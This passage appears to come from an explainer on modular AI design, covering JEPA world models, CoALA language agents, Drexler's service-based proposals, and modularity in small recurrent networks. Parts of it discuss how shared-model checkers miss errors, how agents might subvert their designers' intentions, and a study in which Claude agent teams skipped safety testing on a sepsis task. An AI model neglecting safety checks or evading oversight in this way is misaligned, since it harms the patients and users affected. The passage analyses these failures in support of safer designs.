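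The average error over all the plans is less than 0.05, so the world model would do very well if tested alone, but the actor still chooses the glass door. A more thorough search makes this more likely. An actor that tries ten of the 1,000 plans at random has a 1 per cent chance of including the bad one, while an actor that tries them all is certain to find it. To analyse the world model alone, engineers would have to test it on the plans the actor tends to select, and they can find those only by running the two together.

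### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built and tested part of this design at Meta, with LeCun among the authors. They first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the system to predict the representations of the missing patches by minimising

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

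E(x) is the encoding of the clip with gaps, Δ marks the gaps, and P is the predictor. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the target. The target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the originals. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps training from adjusting the target directly to make it easier to predict. The moving average and the stop-gradient are used to prevent collapse, in place of VICReg's penalties.

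The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 million parameters. It learned from less than 62 hours of robot arm video from the public Droid dataset. It uses the current image, the arm's position and a movement to predict the representation of the next image.

A person gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the predicted representation and the encoding of that photograph. To plan, V-JEPA 2-AC samples candidate movements, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times, whereas step 5 above uses gradients. The arm then makes one movement before the system plans again.

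Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a network that maps images directly to actions, which they fine-tuned on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
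| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials. The results also depend on the set-up, since V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping task.

They also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as roughly a 15-fold advantage. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidate actions, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. Planning with Cosmos never succeeded at picking up and placing an object.

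The failures mostly concern the world model. It has to infer the direction of the arm's movements from a single camera image, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. Prediction errors also accumulate over longer plans. For the pick-and-place tasks, people therefore supplied photographs of two intermediate goals, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. In LeCun's design, the configurator would find those intermediate goals.

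The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. The limit also keeps the planner from choosing movements whose predicted costs are least reliable. Even within the limit, the movement with the lowest predicted cost in one reaching test was about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after every movement makes such errors less serious.

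### A larger predictor and a better encoder

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much larger version from Meta. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. All the predictors used the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. Prediction error fell so regularly as computing power increased that a curve fitted to the predictors with up to 2 billion parameters closely forecast the errors of the two largest.

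They had found early on that this regularity depended on the encoder. Larger predictors improved predictably with V-JEPA 2.1 but not with the original V-JEPA 2, so a finding about how predictors scale may not hold for a different encoder.

Prediction error alone also did not reliably show how well a model would plan. On simple reaching tasks in simulation, models with more training planned better. When the arm had to go around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones, and one with 300 million parameters outperformed one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues attributed this to training the predictors to predict only two steps ahead. After they extended this to ten steps and used sharper images, planning again improved with computing power.

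A trained decoder also turns the predicted representations into video so that people can inspect them. However, the decoder generates three of every four frames itself, so the video may show details that are absent from the representation the planner used.

Zholus and colleagues tested the largest model on a real robot arm, with a single photograph of the final state as its goal. For comparison, they also ran π0-FAST and π0.5, two networks that map images and written instructions directly to actions.

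| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

They caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the systems received their goals in different forms and were trained differently. They suspect π0.5 failed at lifting because words such as "lift" are rare in Droid, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks.

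*Slot-JEPA* (2026) provides evidence that the predictor can be improved separately. In robot-arm tasks, planning with V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time. Replacing only its predictor raised the success rate to 58.3 per cent, and the full Slot-JEPA system, which divides a scene into objects, reached 86.1 per cent.

Changing the encoder has wider effects because it also changes the distances that serve as the cost. The encoder can give two scenes similar representations even when getting from one to the other takes many steps. *VJEPA* (2026), which develops a probabilistic version of JEPA, describes an attempt by other researchers to shape the representation so that distances better reflect how hard a goal is to reach. This should help the planner, but it makes the encoder and the cost even more interdependent.

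### Designed roles or end-to-end training

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against this kind of design. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. Building in human knowledge helps while computing power is fixed, but computing power keeps getting cheaper. On this view, dividing a mind into perception, world model, cost and actor is a human idea that training might improve on. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which researchers train a whole network to produce the right outputs and let any internal divisions develop during training.

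Experience since 2022 has strengthened Sutton's case. That year, LeCun wrote that large language models could do only very limited reasoning, and that giving them a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". People now routinely give them goals in ordinary language, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also count against his assessment. However, The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as expecting language models to become more useful, particularly for writing code, but not to reach human-level intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

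LeCun's defenders can reply that Sutton's argument is mainly about the contents of minds. In the same essay, Sutton urges researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only methods that can discover such things. LeCun's architecture largely follows this advice. It has no hand-written rules about objects, unlike Soar, and RoboJEPA improves with more computing power, much as Sutton recommends.

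This is a good reply for the world model, but it does not cover the whole design. The intrinsic cost builds in the kind of human knowledge that Sutton distrusts, and using a single world model for every task is a guess about how minds work. The fixed roles also create a problem if engineers want to keep the modules separable. Freezing the encoder gives the predictor and the cost a stable input, but then the encoder can never learn from the robot's failures to represent something it has missed, such as a glass door. Training everything together would allow this, but each update could then change what the cost measures. LeCun makes every module differentiable, which permits joint training, but does not say whether the finished agent should use it throughout. Other researchers train a single network with added pressure to keep its functions separate.

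LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to develop world models based on JEPA. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Michael Rabbat, who co-authored V-JEPA 2, leads the company's work on world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would begin with fundamental research and could not release a product within months, as an ordinary AI start-up might. LeCun gave no date for a first world model. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, named AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy among these companies.

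## Language-model agents assembled from separate parts

LeCun's design has a separate network for most of its roles. Builders of language agents usually start with a single trained network, a large language model, and add the other parts as ordinary software. A language model turns one text into another and keeps nothing between calls, so for a long task it needs a program that stores what has happened, chooses the model's next input and carries out the actions it proposes.

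### Soar's plan with a language model inside

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed CoALA, a common scheme for language-model agents. CoALA draws on classical cognitive architectures, with Soar as the main example, and most of its parts have counterparts in those architectures.

| Part of CoALA | What it is in a language agent | Counterpart in Soar |
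|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Variables that persist between calls to the model, such as goals and recent observations | Working memory |
| Episodic memory | Records of the agent's past experiences | Episodic memory |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world and the agent, usually as text | Semantic memory |
| Procedural memory | The agent's code and the language model's weights | Rules |
| Retrieval (internal action) | Copying something from a long-term memory into working memory | Requests through a buffer |
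| Reasoning (internal action) | The model reads part of working memory and adds new text to it | Rules that change working memory |
| Learning (internal action) | Writing to any long-term memory | Chunking, reinforcement learning, and storing facts and episodes |
| Grounding (external action) | Moving a robot, talking to someone or using a website | Commands to the motor system |
| Decision cycle | Propose actions, evaluate them, select one and carry it out | Propose, evaluate, select and apply an operator |

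The biggest difference is in procedural memory. A Soar rule gives a definite response to a pattern, whereas a language model gives a probability, P(Y | X), to every possible continuation Y of a text X, so Sumers and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic set of rules. Programmers no longer have to write a rule for every situation, and the model can often handle situations they did not foresee. However, the model is harder to inspect, because an engineer can print the Soar rule that fired but cannot read a comparable rule from billions of weights.

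One agent that uses all four kinds of action is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and keeps the successful ones in a library of skills. It might learn to fight a zombie as follows:

1. Working memory contains no current task, so the language model proposes one, which is to defeat a zombie.
2. The agent searches its library for relevant skills and retrieves one called "craftStoneSword".
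3. The model writes a new program, "combatZombie", which calls "craftStoneSword" if the player has no sword.
4. The agent runs the program in the game and records what happened in working memory.
5. The model reads this record and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent adds the program to its library. Otherwise the model revises the program and the agent tries again.

The new skill has much the same purpose as a chunk in Soar. However, Soar derives a chunk from the rules that produced the result, while Voyager stores whatever the model wrote if it seemed to work once. Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to the other memories, since it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

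Voyager performed worse without its skill library. The skills are easy to inspect, but some cannot be removed without breaking others. Deleting "craftStoneSword" would also break "combatZombie", and a tester who always gave the player a sword would not notice.

### What engineers can read and replace

Sumers and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant. Its semantic memory holds the items for sale, and its episodic memory holds each customer's purchases and past conversations. The assistant may read both but write only to episodic memory, so it cannot change the stock list or its own code. Ordinary software can enforce these permissions whatever text the model produces.

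An engineer could replace the stock list, delete one customer's history, or log every message between the parts without retraining the model. If the assistant recommends a tent to someone who wanted a sleeping bag, the log shows which records the assistant retrieved and what the model then wrote. The engineer can rerun the request with a different purchase history to see whether the memory caused the error. If it didn't, the log is of little further use, because the model made the decision internally.

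The same model interprets the customer's request, judges the search results and summarises the conversation for episodic memory. Rewriting the instructions for one job need not affect the others, but replacing the model changes all three, and the new model must work from summaries the old one wrote. By Sternberg's criterion, the instructions can be separate modules even though the abilities they depend on are not.

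The boundary between components is partly a matter of choice. Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing it according to controllability and coupling. The live Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as its memory. A proposing step and an evaluating step are best seen as parts of one agent if they are designed to depend on each other, but it may make more sense to call them two agents if each is useful without the other.

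### Cognitive models as templates

CoALA describes the parts an agent can have but gives limited guidance on which ones a particular task needs. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that designers can take whole plans from psychology and from older AI research. Their templates are graphs without loops. Each node is a language model or a software tool, which they treat as a function

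f: L → Δ(L),

where L is the set of possible texts and Δ(L) the set of probability distributions over them. A node runs once it has the outputs of all the nodes that feed into it. Like the category-theoretic diagrams of AGI architectures, a template fixes the connections and leaves open what is inside each node.

The Modular Agentic Planner, which Webb and colleagues based on theories of the prefrontal cortex, has six modules, each a language model with its own role. They can be seen at work in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A decomposer splits the task into subgoals, an actor proposes moves, a monitor checks for errors, a predictor works out where each move would lead, and an evaluator rates the result. An orchestrator coordinates the other modules. The predictor and evaluator have roughly the roles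 of LeCun's world model and cost module, but they exchange text that people can read. The planner did well on this puzzle and on a broader planning benchmark.

Arumugam and Griffiths changed one part of an agent and kept another. Their first agent maintained a written summary of what was known and unknown about its environment. Before acting, it generated one version of the environment that fit the summary and acted as though that version were true. In a game of guessing a hidden code of digits, this worked badly once the agent had found some of the digits. It guessed only codes that could be right, so every later guess included those digits and left less room to test new ones.

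The researchers kept the summary but replaced the parts that chose the guesses with ones that estimated how much effort each guess would take and how much the agent would learn from it. The new agent tested all the unknown digits before working out their order, which was closer to the best possible strategy. The experiment was preliminary and used a single game.

Templates may also matter less for performance than they once did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can often split a task into parts and solve them without a template. Sumers and colleagues had already imagined a future model that would perform the functions of every CoALA component inside its own network. They thought CoALA might still help researchers work out what to look for inside such a network.

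### Language models that write Soar's rules

A designer can also put the language model outside the architecture and use it to supply the architecture's knowledge. Researchers had suggested several ways of combining language models with Soar, but most had been tested only in preliminary experiments. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that turns a description in ordinary language into working Soar rules.

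A language model called the generator writes the rules, using a library of Soar syntax and examples. Soar then runs them. A second language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the generator tries again. The best rules go into the library as examples for later attempts.

The test consisted of 100 water-jug problems, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. Thirty were hard, meaning that the shortest solution took more than ten decisions. Yuan and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it exceeded 500,000 decisions. For comparison, they tested a basic set of hand-written rules, and language models that saw these rules as an example but received no feedback.

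| Source of the rules | Success on all 100 problems | Success on the 30 hard problems | Decisions taken, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 84% | 47% | 3,390 |
| Gemini with one example | 55% | 20% | 2,553 |
| Qwen with one example | 66% | 47% | 2,593 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini | 86% | 77% | 1.76 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 91% | 87% | 1.98 |

Neither language model produced any working rules without an example. A small Gemini model using NL2GenSym did better than a larger Gemini model given one example, so the feedback and the library seem to have mattered more than model size.

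The hand-written rules were deliberately simple and gave the agent little guidance on which move to try, so the huge gain in efficiency over them is less impressive than it looks. They also solved all 70 problems outside the hard group, while NL2GenSym failed on seven of these with Gemini and five with Qwen. NL2GenSym improves its rules by running them on the problem it is trying to solve, so these figures do not measure how well the rules would work on a different problem.

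Removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, removing the syntax library by 17, and removing the growing collection of examples by 14. When any one of the three was missing, the rules needed about a thousand times the minimum number of decisions, so the whole gain in efficiency depended on having all three. Goertzel would expect this pattern from components with strong synergy, but it also means one cannot tell from the efficiency results what each component contributes.

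Once the language model has written the rules, however, Soar can run them without it, and an engineer can read, test and edit each one. A CoALA agent needs its language model at every step. NL2GenSym avoids this dependence, but only for tasks that someone can describe in Soar's symbols, and water-jug problems are unusually easy to describe that way.

### Checkers that share the planner's blind spots

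Designers often add a checking module, like the planner's monitor or NL2GenSym's critic, to catch mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the module it checks. The probability that a bad plan gets through is

P(planner errs) × P(checker misses the error | planner errs).

Suppose a planner gets 10 per cent of its plans wrong. If an independent checker misses 10 per cent of those errors, 1 per cent of all plans are both wrong and approved. If the checker runs on the same model as the planner and tends to miss the same errors, it might miss 60 per cent of them, and 6 per cent of all plans would be both wrong and approved.

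Engineers could easily miss this if they test the checker alone. It may catch 90 per cent of errors that people have planted and appear as good as the independent checker. Engineers would have to test it on the planner's own errors to see the problem.

Adding more copies of the checker hardly helps, because they share a model and miss many of the same errors. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 plans are wrong, the shared model cannot recognise 56 of these errors, and each copy misses a tenth of the other 44. One copy then lets through about 60 bad plans, and two copies let through about 56. If the checkers were independent and each missed a tenth of all the errors, one would let through about 10 bad plans and two would let through about 1.

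Some checks avoid the problem because they do not rely on the model's judgement. If NL2GenSym's generator writes a rule with faulty syntax, the rule will fail in Soar even if the critic judges it correct. But many tasks, such as judging whether a business plan is wise, have no such test.

### General capability from separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of specialised services could provide the same general capability as a single self-improving agent that can do everything. Discussions of advanced AI have often assumed such an agent. Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents, and another might design aircraft parts. The collection could keep expanding because some of its services would develop new ones.

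He argues that AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing a network or running a test, and that AI can automate them one at a time. Progress would then accelerate without any single system having to rewrite itself. Development would also stay separate from use, so developers could test a finished translation service thoroughly before releasing it, and the service would not need to be able to build other AI systems.

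Drexler accepts that individual services may be opaque, but he thinks people can still understand and control the whole system if they know what each service is for, what information and computing power it gets, and which other services it can communicate with. His argument relies on explicit connections between services rather than explicit contents, and it resembles the case for CoALA's logs and permissions.

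*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several conversations with Drexler, questions many of his conclusions. It objects that the more powerful each service is, the harder it becomes to ensure that the service is safe by itself. Weaker services would be easier to check, but someone would then have to combine them into a system that could compete with a single agent. Drexler concedes that his approach would only mitigate the problem of controlling AGI agents, and that researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

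Since 2019, companies have built many services on a few general-purpose models instead of training a separate model for each task. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapts his proposal to such models. Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise and compare them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines. People would set the goals, and independent monitors would help them revise the plan as results came in. Drexler thinks this suits large projects such as building a factory, while a single agent may be enough to drive a car.

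An open agency's plans should be easier to inspect than a single agent's, because the systems that carry them out must be able to read them. Drexler adds that critics can reject any plan its proposer explains badly.

He also stresses that the proposal separates roles rather than systems, and that one highly capable model could in principle fill every role. This makes the proposal practical, but it also makes it less certain that the critics are independent. If the same model writes and criticises the plans, the 6 per cent figure is a better guide than the 1 per cent figure. An open agency would need critics that make different errors as well as follow different instructions.

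### Do sound parts make a sound whole?

A commenter on Drexler's post objected that the agency as a whole could go wrong even if its members were mostly well aligned, meaning that they did what people intended. The commenter's example was the pressure to obtain a larger budget. If more expensive proposals promise more and so tend to win, spending will keep growing even when every planner writes honest proposals and follows the rules.

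Another reader replied that any deception would be recorded in the logs, and that people would stop using a model once they caught it deceiving them. The first reader answered that the objection was about the system, not individual agents. The second reader then proposed having one agent plan, another act, and 10 to 20 others check each plan. The plans would also have to stay within limits that people had set.

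These replies are reasonable when the threat is a bad plan or a dishonest agent. They are less convincing for the budget example, because each proposal there would pass inspection. A fixed limit on total spending would help, but someone has to anticipate the problem to set one. Twenty checkers that run on the same model may catch little that the first one misses.

### Teams of agents that run on one model

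Earlier work had found that teams of language agents sometimes behaved less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues reported experiments designed to find out why, and which changes to the team would help.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

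The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, because catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and a budget of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 people, half of the 28 with sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard. A second task, recommending news articles, involved a trade-off between avoiding misinformation and getting more views.

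In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight pieces, and eight coders, who could not message one another, each wrote one piece. All nine agents ran on the same model but had separate conversations. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and type of team. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

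| Model | Sepsis: share of cases caught | News: share of recommendations without misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. In Fodor's terms, the agents behaved differently in situ than in isolation. Testing the model alone or testing a team on a different task would not have predicted how a team of these agents would behave.

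Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients with sepsis, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours.

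This analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. The same adjustment also explained much less of the gap on the news task, reducing the single agent's advantage only from 12 points to 10.

The coders were mostly following instructions. A module should usually keep to its own piece of work, and an agent that rewrites other agents' code could cause different problems. But the safety of the finished program depended on all the pieces together, and none of the eight coding assignments covered it.

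The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how the team worked. They tested several forms of review: separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. None was reliable, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The next table shows how much the other main changes improved the original team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

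| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Have the manager write a safety specification for everyone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Make one coder the safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Use both the specification and the safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Combining this role with the specification was the most reliable remedy, but it closed only about two-thirds of the average gap on the news task. The two measures seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, more testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit but only 6 per cent of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each coder more cautious within its own piece.

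A third set of tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results for Opus 4.1. Combining an independent ethics lead with a safety document improved the proposals' ethics the most. A Claude model scored these proposals too, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

However, shared blind spots cannot fully explain the failures on the sepsis task. With three of the five models, a single agent caught far more cases than a team did, so these models could recognise the problem. The agents in the teams often failed to look for it, or did nothing about it when they found it. Reviewers running on a different model might still catch more, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams whose agents all used the same model.

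## Recurrent networks in which the modules are not groups of neurons

A language agent's memories and permissions are ordinary software, but the model at its centre is a trained network, and nobody designed any internal divisions it may have. Researchers have studied how such divisions arise in much smaller recurrent networks, which can remember earlier inputs because they feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. These networks have only a few hundred artificial neurons, so researchers can record all their activity, switch off any part and repeat the experiment on newly trained copies.

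In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks, most of which neuroscientists commonly give to animals. The networks received stimuli and a signal indicating which task to perform. In the Anti task, for example, a network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the DM1 task, it had to report the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether different tasks would end up using different neurons.

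### Fractional task variance

Their measure compares how much a neuron's activity varies from one stimulus to another in two tasks. For tasks A and B, a neuron's fractional task variance is

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B),

where V_A and V_B are the variances of its activity in the two tasks. A neuron that responds to stimuli only in task A scores 1, one that responds only in task B scores −1, and one with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

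The result depended mainly on the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its activity. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows without limit for positive ones. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or a similar function developed more than five clusters of neurons, each specialised for a few related tasks. About 80 per cent of the networks with tanh, or a version of it that cannot go below zero, had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return.

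In the clustered networks, silencing a cluster impaired the tasks that shared a particular computation but not other tasks. Researchers still use this approach. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, for example, applies the same measure to networks trained on five tasks, then silences the shared and specialised clusters one at a time.

Training history also mattered. When networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protected what they already knew, most neurons were mixed, meaning they served both tasks that Yang and colleagues compared. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks also showed mostly mixed neurons.

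### Two functions mixed in two neurons

A neuron-by-neuron measure can miss a clean separation between functions. Suppose a network tracks two quantities, *a* for one function and *b* for another. Its first neuron carries *a* + *b* and its second carries *a* − *b*. Later parts of the network recover *a* as half the sum of the two activities and *b* as half the difference. Both neurons vary equally with *a* and *b*, so if one task varies only *a* and the other varies only *b* by the same amount, both neurons have an FTV of 0.

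The table shows what happens when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The "sum direction" is the pattern in which both neurons rise together, and the "difference direction" is the one in which the first rises as the second falls.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered *a* | Recovered *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum direction off | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
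| Difference direction off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron distorts both quantities. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the two directions, so that setting either coordinate to zero removes one quantity and leaves the other unchanged.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found something similar in networks trained on 15 tasks. The tanh networks had clusters, but these did not correspond to individual neurons. They explain that a network keeps computations from interfering by giving them perpendicular patterns of activity. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. If activity cannot be negative, every product must be zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns. Tanh activity can be negative, so two tanh neurons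 can both be active in the perpendicular patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), as in the example.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the version of tanh that never goes below zero rarely produced more than two clusters in the 2019 experiments. Driscoll and colleagues also penalised high activity during training, which may have encouraged neurons to specialise.

The clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks share. For instance, tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with one position on the ring for each direction. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response, because the network could no longer turn the stored direction into an output. Each task therefore uses several modules, which it shares with other tasks, much as in Soar. If so, two tasks should use largely separate modules only when they have few steps in common.

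### Reorder, rotate or stretch

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned the idea into a test with three levels. They represent a network's activity as a list of numbers **h**, one per neuron, and look for a matrix Q that converts it into

**z** = Q**h** = [**z**_A, **z**_B, **z**_res].

The first two blocks are subspaces intended for functions A and B, and the third, the residual, holds everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

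- It may only reorder the neurons. If this is enough, the functions occupy separate groups of neurons.
- It may rotate the activity space, as in the two-neuron example. This preserves all lengths and angles.
- It may be any reversible linear map that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. This can separate patterns that are not perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1), which no rotation can place on separate axes.

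The limit on stretching matters because removing one of two nearly parallel directions can greatly enlarge the remaining activity. If the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the activity (0, 1) equals −10 times the first plus 10 times the second. Removing the first leaves (10, 1), which is about ten times as large as the original activity.

To find Q, Saha and colleagues recorded activity during both tasks and trained a simple readout on each subspace. They adjusted Q and the readouts together to minimise

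error of A's readout from **z**_A + error of B's readout from **z**_B + a penalty that depends on the level.

This makes each subspace sufficient for its task, but does not directly prevent it from containing information about the other task. To test the separation, they ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted the activity with Q, set one subspace to zero and converted the result back. An engineer would have to do the same to switch off such a module, because the module is not a group of neurons that could be deleted.

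### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues summarise the two ablations in a single number, the double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is off, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops when the other task's subspace is off. The formula subtracts the larger side effect (C) from the smaller intended effect (S), so one strong dissociation cannot make up for a weak one.

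For example, ten tanh networks were trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. The table gives the average accuracy after each ablation with a linear map.

| Switched off | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 2.6 and 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. This is a stronger result than it looks, because each question has two possible answers, so a network that guesses still scores 50 per cent and the index can hardly exceed 0.37. Reordering and rotation both gave values near zero on this task. Removing the residual also lowers the score by about 15 points on each task, so these networks contain two separable parts and a shared remainder.

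Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 of Yang's tasks. They chose Anti and DM1 as a pair that should share little computation. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of neurons had activity that varied over three times as much in one task as in the other (an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5), compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh network.

| How the activity is divided | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
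|---|---|---|
| Neurons grouped by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned regrouping of the tanh neurons reached an index of only 0.08, so the neuron-level analysis would have failed even with better sorting. An index of 0.00 means that the side effects of silencing those neurons were at least as large as the weaker intended effect, not that silencing them had no effect. A rotation adds much less in the softplus network, where neurons already specialise.

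### Could the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues specified which tasks the search should separate, and a flexible enough search might find a separation that the network does not use. A network can contain information that it does not use. In the motion and colour networks, for example, an older method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

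Removing the larger subspaces did change behaviour, and several controls suggest that flexibility alone cannot explain this. For each of the ten networks, Saha and colleagues tried 100 maps that stretched the activity space exactly as much as the learned map but in random directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.01 for those trained on shuffled answers.

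A better control uses pairs of tasks that share computation. DM1 has one version with a delay between the two stimuli and another in which the network must ignore some of the input. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index for DM1 and either version stayed at or below 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The method can therefore give a low index, and it does so for tasks that share computation, as expected from the account by Driscoll and colleagues.

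Every 100 rounds of training, Saha and colleagues estimated how selectively the map would impair the two tasks, and they kept the version with the highest estimated selectivity. They tested the chosen map on new trials, which guards against chance results, but the procedure still favours any direction that produces a dissociation, whatever the reason.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes one reason to worry, which is that a direction can carry information the network ignores and also affect a pathway that is normally inactive. An earlier version (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. In the worked example below, the input is 3 and the output equals the third unit plus twice the second. The suspect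 direction is the one in which the first two units rise together.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspect direction replaced with its value for an input of 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
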